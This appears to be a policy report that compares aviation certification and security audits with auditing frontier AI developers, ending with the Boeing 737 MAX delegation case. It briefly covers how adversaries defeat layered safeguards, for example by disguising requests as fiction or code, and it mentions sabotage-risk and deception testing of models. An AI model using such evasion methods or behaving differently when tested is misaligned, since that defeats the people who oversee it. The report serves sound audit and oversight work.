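# Aviation and Cybersecurity Audits as Models for AI Auditing: Which Analogues Hold

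## What does an audit establish, and what does it need in order to work?

In an audit, someone other than the maker checks claims, systems or practices against a standard and reports a conclusion others can rely on. Modern auditing dates from the nineteenth century, when investors were sending more money across borders than ever before, much of it to finance American railroads. Many industries acquired outside checks only after something went badly wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the example of American medicines, which have needed approval before sale since a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation moved earlier, with the Air Commerce Act of 1926 making some certification compulsory in the United States. Industry leaders campaigned for the act because they thought commercial flying would never reach its potential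 without federal safety standards.

Frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance, have grown without such a regime. Researchers and lawmakers who want one often start from older industries. For example, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical trials and civil aviation as models but calls the analogies imperfect. But aviation is too broad to compare as a whole, because it includes design approvals, factory audits, accident investigations and much else, and each of these works, where it does work, for different reasons.

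### Audit, evaluation, certification, attestation, accreditation

People use the word "audit" loosely, but an examination is an audit only if it compares something with a standard or a claim. An accountant who checks a charity's books and reports whether its published accounts are fair is doing an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems from nursing homes to children's toys, separates first-party audits, which a company runs on its own products, from second-party audits on behalf of a customer and third-party audits by an ostensibly independent outsider. Only third-party audits clearly fit the definition above.

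An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. It is like a crash test, which measures what happens to one car at one speed. An auditor may use the result as evidence, but the test alone cannot show whether the manufacturer's advertising is true or whether the factory builds every car like the one tested. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had to correct the confusion between evaluations and audits in descriptions of its own work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that the organisation "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

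Certification is a formal decision that a product, organisation or person meets a stated standard. One example is the UL mark found on lamps, which the testing company Underwriters Laboratories puts on some 22 billion products a year. An attestation is a signed professional opinion on whether an organisation's description of its controls is fair and the controls work. A shop that outsources its wages to a payroll company might ask for one to learn whether the company protects bank details as it says it does. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw accreditation from a food auditor who certifies a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness.

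AI auditing does not yet have a settled vocabulary. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an advocacy group's review of policy proposals from September 2026, uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing integrated AI systems, counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor should be. About two thirds of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, so some of this disorder is due to the field being young.

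Even a well-run audit establishes less than people tend to assume, because its conclusion applies only to a particular scope, standard and date. The facial recognition company Clearview AI once advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method, while lawsuits were challenging how it had collected the faces. Raji and colleagues use the case to show how a company can turn a narrow result into a broad reassurance. The confidence an audit provides is also limited. Financial auditors offer "reasonable assurance" that accounts are free of serious misstatement, but much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. Accountants call this the expectations gap, and Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate deceit. Their proposal includes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for stating how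 much confidence an audit of a frontier developer gives.

### Who checks what in aviation and in information security

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks an aircraft at several stages. It first approves the design by issuing a type certificate, after a process that the FAA's *How it Works* divides into seven phases. The textbook *Airworthiness* notes that a type certificate does not by itself authorise anyone to fly. After auditing the manufacturer's quality system, the FAA grants a production certificate, which permits the manufacturer to build duplicates of the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design and is in a safe condition. If a danger shows up later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive to correct it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering,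 describe all of these as the work of a single branch of the FAA. Other FAA staff oversee pilots and airlines, including how airlines train crews and maintain their fleets. Internationally, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits whether states are capable of supervising aviation.

Information security has no such central authority, and its checks developed separately to cover different things. Organisations commonly have their controls, the rules and routines that protect their data, checked through SOC 2, an attestation by an accounting firm, or through certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Products have separate schemes. Under the Common Criteria, for example, a licensed laboratory examines a smart card or a firewall against published security requirements, and a national body certifies the result.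 A penetration test checks live defences through an authorised, time-limited attack on a computer system to find weaknesses and show what an intruder could reach. The testers look for unexpected failures, chain small weaknesses together, and deliver a ranked list of repairs instead of a pass or fail. Central banks run demanding versions of these tests for the financial sector, including the Bank of England's CBEST and the European TIBER-EU framework. Many firms also have a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outside researchers for flaws they report.

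### Outside scrutiny of AI developers at the start of 2026

The fullest description of AI practice before the recent wave of legislation comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose survey covers the period to December 2025. The paper has more than forty authors, several of them from organisations that specialise in evaluating models. They have first-hand knowledge, which they say they rely on where no published source exists, but also an interest in seeing the field grow. They still conclude that frontier AI auditing, which they define as rigorous third-party checking with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist.

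Most outside evaluators had black-box access, which let them send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any paying customer can. White-box access, to the model's weights and inner workings, was highly limited. Evaluators seldom if ever received training data or even basic documents on how a company had trained and deployed its model. They seldom got access more than a few weeks before a launch and often had only days for the work, whereas aviation certification takes months. They lost some of that time to low rate limits and to software faults that appeared hours into a test. Some providers, when overloaded, quietly substituted a weaker version of the model.

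The results described each system only as it was when tested. Companies changed their systems often, sometimes during an evaluation, without letting outsiders repeat the assessment, and outsiders had few ways to tell that a system had changed. Evaluators negotiated individual, private contracts that set what they could examine and publish, and regulators and the public usually did not see the terms. The public got its information mainly from system cards, the reports that developers issue about new models, and some of these mentioned outside testers without naming them. Evaluators needed to stay on good terms with a developer to get access to its next model, which put implicit pressure on them to be lenient.

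Outside assessors paid even less attention to organisations than to models. Some developers hired conventional security auditors and held documents such as SOC 2 reports. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture, and found little outside work on governance, on systems that companies use only internally, or on controls against customers who spread a harmful task over several accounts. They also knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. The AI auditing workforce was small, probably a few hundred people worldwide. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, had perhaps 15 to 20, while the British government's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

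Some exceptions show that deeper access was at least possible. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. For the review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels. British and American government institutes also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

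Outside checks have since entered voluntary commitments and state law. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have committed to independent external evaluation where they can find qualified assessors. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California followed in September with a framework for verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

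### Six conditions

How much an audit achieves depends on its design. The six conditions below are this report's own synthesis of comparative work on audit regimes. The main source is Raji and colleagues, who compare regimes on five features: the scope of the audit, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access, professional standards, and what happens after the audit. Their survey is selective and mostly American, and its evidence is uneven. It is fairly strong on the effect of who pays the auditor, but mixed on whether licensing or rotating auditors improves quality. They also warn that the features may interact. Access, for example, might be worth little to an auditor who is not independent. A mechanism that meets five of the conditions may therefore fail outright because it doesn't meet the sixth.

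1. There is an agreed standard that an auditor can measure against. Where guidance is loose, results scatter: under the same US guidance on climate disclosure, some companies published figures on emissions and energy use, others offered boilerplate, and others left the subject out. A written code is not always enough. In one study food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code, although a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. Aviation can often work with a number, as when *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* gives the limit for a catastrophic system failure as one in a billion per flight hour, with the further rule that no single fault may cause it.

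2. Failures are reported back and correct the standard. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, observe that aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines each have an independent body that keeps standards under review, which matters because a fixed standard protects only against the dangers its drafters knew about. American aviation authorities tightened theirs considerably after accidents such as the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon.

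3. The audited thing stays the same long enough for the result to mean something. Accountants have it easy here, since last year's transactions will not change. Aviation gets the same stability by rule: a manufacturer may go on building copies of an approved design, but a modification to the design needs an amended or supplemental certificate.

4. The audited thing does not change its behaviour because someone is testing it. A wing bends under load in the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room. Organisations are less reliable. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during periods when inspections took place, and other research found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, though announced visits could be better for spotting organisational problems. TIBER-EU tests deal with the difficulty by keeping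 the bank's own defenders in the dark about the attack.

5. The auditor can see enough, and can understand it. These are separate demands. An analysis of factory monitoring by the accounting firm PwC found that its audits had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and the interviews beforehand. On the side of understanding, a study of supply chains found that better-trained teams discovered significantly more violations. Sometimes the finished product is the wrong place to look: for medicines and nuclear plants, Manheim and colleagues argue, nobody can judge safety from the end result, so inspectors have to follow the process that led to it. An aviation authority likewise receives the drawings and specifications that make up a design, and does not have to infer them from the aircraft.

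6. The auditor does not lose by reporting bad news, and someone acts on it. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common pool instead of from the firm they were inspecting. Car owners supply the converse, since they tend not to return to emissions testing stations that fail their vehicles. A bug bounty turns the incentive round, because the researcher earns money only by finding a flaw and earns more for a serious one. The finding still has to lead somewhere, which may mean a repair, a penalty or publication. The board that oversees American financial auditors uses the threat of publication with some finesse, keeping certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm puts the defects right within twelve months. Without any such consequence, and with the company choosing the auditor, paying the bill and setting the scope,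 Raji and colleagues doubt that a third-party audit differs in practice from a company checking itself.

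## Can an AI model be certified as an aircraft is?

Aircraft certification depends most on the first of the six conditions, an agreed standard. Before building a wing, a designer knows how strong it must be and what evidence the authority will accept. Aviation authorities now want to bring machine learning into aircraft on similar terms, and they have begun with fixed models that do narrow jobs. A general-purpose model is much harder to certify, because nobody has written down everything it must and must not do, and because testing alone proves less than most people expect.

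### From application to airworthiness certificate

A manufacturer that wants a type certificate first agrees with the authority on a certification basis, which is the list of regulations the design has to meet. Most come from a standing code for that class of aircraft, and the authority writes special conditions for any feature the code does not cover. The manufacturer and the authority then agree on a means of compliance for each item on the list, which may be a calculation, laboratory test, test flight, inspection or a mixture of these.

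Wing strength is a simple case. A wing must carry the heaviest load expected in service without harmful permanent bending, and one and a half times that load for three seconds without breaking. Engineers calculate the loads, then usually pull a full-size wing upwards in a test rig until the load passes the required level. The result is a clear pass or fail against a standard that everybody agreed on years before.

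The authority checks the evidence as it comes in. The FAA reviews the design and the proposed methods, tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air, and evaluates what maintenance it will need. It delegates some of the work to manufacturers' own employees. A new aircraft type takes five to nine years to receive its type certificate.

The production and airworthiness certificates then link the design to individual aircraft. At the factory, the authority checks how the manufacturer controls its suppliers, drawings and defective parts, and an inspector examines each finished aircraft and its records. These checks allow evidence from a few test aircraft to apply to thousands of others.

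This last stage would be easy for AI developers in one respect, because copies of a model's weights are exact. A regulator could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights in service with that of the weights evaluators tested. But hidden instructions, filters and software tools also affect how a model behaves, and some providers have swapped in weaker versions when overloaded, so a conformity check would have to cover all of these too. Such a check looks feasible and would fix a weakness in current evaluations.

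### How bad, and how often

One load test is not enough for electrical, hydraulic or flight control systems, which can fail in thousands of combinations. Engineers therefore work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or went wrong, and rank the results by severity. The ranking determines how often each failure is allowed to occur and how strictly the manufacturer must develop any software involved.

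| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
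| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from the accident record and a guess. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together could cause at most one such accident per ten million flight hours. The regulators then arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

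AI has no such accident record to divide up, and it isn't clear what unit should replace the flight hour. One failure per billion requests would be excellent if the failure were a bad recipe, but it might be intolerable if it were a working method for making a pathogen. A developer and a regulator could agree on severity classes for AI, but they would have to choose the permitted frequencies largely by judgment.

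### Why flying alone cannot prove one in a billion

Suppose that engineers run n independent trials of something with an unknown failure rate p, and see no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the trials have not ruled out at 95% confidence, they set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the strongest supported claim is therefore that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand.

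To support a claimed rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly those hours. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Aviation avoids this problem by analysing the design. An aircraft might have three control channels, any one of which can fly it. Testing each channel for 3,000 hours without a failure can establish that it fails at most once in a thousand hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three channels in the same hour is at most one thousandth cubed, or one in a billion. The hard part is showing that they are independent. Engineers look for anything that could disable all three, such as a shared power supply, a burst tyre that cuts all three lines, or a mechanic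 who makes the same mistake on each channel.

Redundancy does little to protect against software errors, because three identical computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Authorities therefore don't ask manufacturers to demonstrate a failure rate for software. Instead, they accept DO-178C, a standard for how to develop it, which has 71 objectives for level A, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. Tests must run every statement in the code at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

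The core of the standard is tracing, which Zietsman (2026) describes in detail in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. At level A, engineers link system requirements to high-level software requirements, those to low-level requirements, and those to source code. A reader can then follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, or trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works perfectly.

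Tracing gives an auditor reason to be confident about untested situations, because the designers can account for everything in the program. It does not prove that level A software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Zietsman credits aviation's rules with making its software among the most reliable in any safety-critical field, but offers no comparison that would separate the rules' effect from that of the rest of the system.

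### Ten thousand clean prompts

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. If evaluators send 10,000 prompts and find no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a hypothetical billion requests a day, that is up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the evaluators would need to send 3 billion prompts without a serious failure.

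Prompts cost less than flight hours, so a very large test is more feasible for an AI model than for an aircraft. But a person or program still has to judge the answers. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If the judge cannot recognise a certain kind of failure at all, such as a subtle flaw in computer code, no number of prompts can limit how often that failure might occur.

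The bound also assumes independent trials. Evaluators often produce test prompts by varying a smaller set of templates. If 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and the model treats all variants of a template alike, the evaluators have effectively run only 100 trials. The bound then rises to 3 in 100, or 30 million failures a day.

The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose that the evaluators left out the kinds of prompts that make up 1% of real requests, perhaps those in a language they don't speak or with a very long document attached. The test would then give no information about 10 million requests a day. A developer can reduce the problem by sampling its own traffic, with due care for privacy, but it cannot sample the traffic of a model it hasn't released, and people find new uses for new models.

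Adversaries make the problem worse because they search for failures. If a model fails at exactly the upper bound, 3 times in 10,000, someone who made about 2,300 independent attempts would have an even chance of getting a forbidden answer, and someone who made 10,000 would have a 95% chance. Real attackers do better by learning from each refusal, and once one finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate measured on ordinary prompts is then irrelevant. Weather does not pose this problem for aircraft designers, since turbulence does not depend on where the airframe is weakest. Aviation treats sabotage as a security matter and leaves it out of its failure probabilities.

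Many AI developers already use redundancy, as aircraft designers do. They put several barriers in the way of a harmful request, such as an input filter, a model trained to refuse, and an output filter. If each barrier missed one harmful request in a thousand and the misses were independent, only one in a billion would get through. But a request disguised as fiction or written in code may get past all three for the same reason, much as one burst tyre can cut three hydraulic lines. Extra barriers are still well worth having, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only after someone has shown that they don't share weaknesses, which is hard to show when attackers are looking for those weaknesses.

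### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation authorities have had to face part of this problem because manufacturers want to use neural networks for tasks such as recognising a runway. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, and no engineer can point to the weights that fulfil a particular requirement. The FAA acknowledged in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design.

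Zietsman, like much of the aviation literature, emphasizes that AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. This seems a smaller problem than the lack of traceability. A developer can switch off random sampling, and a frozen network will then behave almost as repeatably as other software, but its designers still won't be able to trace what it does to a requirement.

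The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. A learned system in flight is therefore the same one the engineers tested. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning systems may end up "weakening their original safety profile" as they adapt. In the roadmap, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and adjusting the methods as experience accumulates. It also keeps responsibility with the designer, and for that reason objects to calling an AI system a copilot.

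SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Their draft is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The first issue of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer, and only models that do not adapt after training. It goes no higher than software level C, which the table above assigns to "major" failures, and these are allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. A manufacturer might still use such a model near a more critical function if independent, conventional equipment guarded against its errors.

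Progress has been slow even within these limits. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A study due in mid-2027 will cover how the standard might extend to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples.

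The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is meanwhile writing regulations. Its substitute for tracing is "learning assurance", which focuses on the data and the training process. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) identifies the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the AI component is supposed to work, as central to learning assurance. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation directors, asks for evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain", including how representative the data are, robustness tests, and monitoring in service.

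EASA's plans distinguish systems that assist a person, systems that cooperate with a person and act under human oversight, and advanced automation that may run with little or no human intervention. Its first regulatory proposal, published in November 2025, covers the first two. Comments closed in March, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June also covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

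Much of the method for certifying AI in aircraft is still unsettled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

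One experimental case shows how far certification can go under good conditions. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is specified by a large table that gives the right manoeuvre for each situation. Engineers can train a small neural network to reproduce the table and then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, which no sample of tests could show. This proof is possible because the table already defines the right answer in every situation. As Zietsman explains, the guarantee holds only if the table's assumptions do, such as perfect sensors and another aircraft that cooperates.

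### A model with no declared domain

No such answer sheet exists for a general-purpose model, and its developer cannot say much about the domain either. For a camera system that guides landings, one of the use cases in EASA's 2024 guidance, designers might specify the runway types, approach angles, distances and visibility. They could then collect images across that range, check for gaps, and have the system switch itself off outside that range. A general-purpose model, by contrast, accepts almost any text in almost any language, often along with images, files and access to other software. Its intended function is something like "help the user", and people disagree about what counts as help.

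A usage policy is a poor replacement for an operating domain because it only sets out what customers may not do, whereas a landing system's limits also determine what the test team samples. Airline pilots are also licensed and trained on their aircraft's limits, while most chatbot users have never read the terms.

One alternative is to certify applications instead of models. A hospital might use a language model only to draft discharge letters, for example, and an auditor could test it on a fair sample of them. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools in aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output without checking it. Certifying applications is sensible and may be enough for many ordinary errors, but it leaves out some of the risks that led lawmakers to single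 out frontier developers. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the danger comes from the breadth of its abilities, and certifying the model for discharge letters does not address that danger.

### Permission before training and before release

Supporters of aviation-style rules reply that a regulator can require permission without having a perfect standard. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes this approach, called approval regulation, in detail. A company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The proposal adapts the FAA's type certification to frontier models and uses some of its vocabulary.

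A company planning to train a model with more computing power than a set threshold would first apply for a training authorisation. The application would include details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities would develop, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. While the regulator monitored the training, it would work with the company to draw up a certification basis, listing the requirements for release, and a plan of experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the company would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful applicant would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions of legal use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

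The training authorisation goes beyond what aviation does, and for good reason. While an unfinished airliner in a hangar poses little danger to the public, a model can be dangerous before its release because thieves might copy the weights or the company might use it internally.

*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record as evidence that approval works. It counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people. Pilots, controllers and maintenance crews had a part in both the safe period and the collision, so neither is a clean measure of type certification. The safety record is evidence for aviation's whole system, and a proposal that copies only one element cannot assume the same results.

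The proposal lists several of its own difficulties. A company might use a model internally without permission, a threshold based on computing power might be a bad filter, and the paperwork might slow innovation. The two most serious difficulties are writing a standard whose requirements are specific, demonstrable and comprehensive, and designing a reliable experiment for each requirement.

Suppose a regulator requires that a model not enable a beginner to produce a dangerous pathogen. The company recruits 100 beginners, gives them the model and a harmless substitute task, and none succeeds. By the 3/n rule, up to 3 in 100 similar people might still succeed, and the model may have millions of users. The experiment is useful, and far better than a questionnaire, but it falls well short of what an aviation engineer would mean by a demonstration. It also doesn't test for dangers that nobody listed,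 and aviation's lists are long partly because regulators kept adding to them after accidents.

Approval regulation could still be worthwhile. A company that needs permission has a strong reason to hand over information early, and the regulator can refuse permission when the evidence is poor. *Certified Safe* recommends considering approval gates under any regulatory regime, partly because they encourage transparency and compliance. The certificate would mean that a model had met the listed requirements on a certain date. Calling the model "certified safe" would encourage people to read more into the certificate than that, a misunderstanding accountants call the expectations gap.

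### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is another way to deal with the missing standard. The developer has to make a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear industry uses them too. Engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

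For an AI model, the main claim might be that offering it through a monitored online service will not appreciably raise the risk of a biological attack. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and cite trials with beginners and experts. If the model does have the knowledge, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards would stop nearly all attempts and that staff would notice the rest in time. The 10,000 clean prompts would appear in the diagram as support for one small claim, along with their assumptions. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step in the argument.

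A safety case suits AI better than a fixed checklist does. It can cover designs that existing rules did not anticipate, and it requires the developer to state the intended use, the safeguards and the assumptions. For instance, a safety case for an online service would plainly not cover a release of the weights, which would let anyone remove the safeguards. But the developer chooses the claims and has good reason to choose ones it can support. "Safe enough" also still needs a threshold. Aviation has its table of severities and probabilities, while an AI reviewer would have to decide what "appreciably" means.

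A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed recently, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe anyway. An AI developer preparing a safety case for the successor to a popular model could easily make the same kind of assumption. The best protection is a reviewer who is competent, independent and free to reject the argument.

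### Certifying the instructions

Zietsman, writing in June 2026, accepts that aviation's rules do not work for AI systems and proposes applying them to the written documents that help govern those systems. One such document is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. An auditor can check whether such a document is complete because its text is fixed, unlike the model's behaviour. Zietsman wants each document to link its rules to evidence that the system follows them, define what evidence would be sufficient, and state when that evidence expires. An instruction to "review outputs before accepting them" would not pass, because it leaves open what the reviewer should look for and what should happen if something is wrong.

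The best argument for this is that a language model will produce an answer even when its instructions are incomplete. In ordinary software, a programmer often discovers a gap in the requirements when trying to write the code and finding it can't be done. A language model doesn't provide that check, so the document is the last place someone is likely to notice the gap.

Zietsman had five AI models score 34 real governance documents on seven criteria. Thirty-two documents got less than half marks, and none stated when it would expire. The finding about expiry is more convincing because it depends little on how generous the raters were. The low scores depend a good deal on the choice of criteria, since only 37% of the documents fell below half on an earlier version with five criteria. Zietsman also designed the scoring system, and admits that using it to find a gap does not validate it.

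Zietsman concedes that a complete document doesn't make a model comply with it, and claims only that stated limits and expiry conditions give people an auditable reason to intervene. Unlike most rules about AI behaviour, these statements are easy to require and check. No one has yet shown that organisations with better documents have fewer failures. Until someone does, an auditor who approves the document should be careful not to imply anything about the model.

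## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about makers certifying their own work?

Under delegated certification, aircraft manufacturers' own employees make many of the checks for a type certificate on the FAA's behalf. AI developers also do most of the safety testing of their own models. Both arrangements depend on how far outsiders can trust a maker to judge its own work, a question that drew public attention after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months.

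### Why the FAA delegates, and how

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a modern airliner, and the people who understand a design best usually work for the company that made it. The FAA has delegated some of this work since the 1920s, and authorities in Europe and elsewhere run similar programmes.

The current American version, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. When Boeing submits evidence that a design meets a regulation, a delegate in this unit can decide whether it does. The FAA is supposed to reserve decisions on new or safety-critical features for its own engineers and to review the delegates' work according to risk. It remains legally responsible for the result.

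The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as delegates, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing chose the delegates, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The change spared the FAA many routine questions but made it harder for a worried delegate to reach anyone outside the company. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior.

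### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose seemed to be pointing too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The software used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

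In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in internal documents for years but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s, and a delegate approved the plan. Boeing has since pointed out that the team decided to keep the name MCAS, but the same record shows that the name was for internal use. The description was technically accurate, and Boeing did call MCAS new in some documents it gave the FAA.

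On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds and gave it more power over the aircraft. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot did. Boeing did not update its certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw its delegates. The FAA's test pilots learned of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the agency's other offices.

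Some of Boeing's delegates and one of their advisers asked the right questions about MCAS, but none of their concerns reached the FAA. In December 2015, one delegate asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger the software. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly, and Boeing made minor adjustments after deciding that there was no real violation of a requirement. That month, the adviser asked what the software would do with faulty sensor data, and a colleague answered that it would shut down immediately.

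On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS the following January, while the MAX was still flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority had done so.

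The MAX stayed grounded until November 2020. HSToday reported that, to recertify it, the FAA itself decided whether the design changes complied with the rules instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing. Even then, according to an investigation by the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Roger Wicker, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

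### What "96% delegated" measures

In 2018, Boeing certified 96% of its own work, according to an unnamed FAA official cited in a July 2019 *New York Times* article. Critics often repeat this figure, but it describes Boeing's work in general, a year after the FAA certified the MAX.

The nearest official figure, from FAA data, is that four American manufacturers approved 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* explains that such percentages count certification plans and the items due under each plan. They do not measure hours of work or level of risk, so a routine report on cabin fittings may count for as much as the safety assessment of a flight control system.

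During the MAX project, the FAA increased the number of tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 (32%) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before certification. Other counts differ. A consultant's draft slide that the FAA (2023) released puts Boeing's share at 39% before ODA and 82% after it, whereas Aviation Week describes shares above 90% as routine for several decades.

Which tasks the FAA delegates matters more than what percentage it delegates. Delegating 96% of the work could be safe if the FAA kept everything new and dangerous, but even 30% could be reckless if it included MCAS. An international panel that reviewed the certification for the FAA found that the agency had first kept the MCAS safety documents, then delegated them to Boeing.

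### How much pressure were the delegates under?

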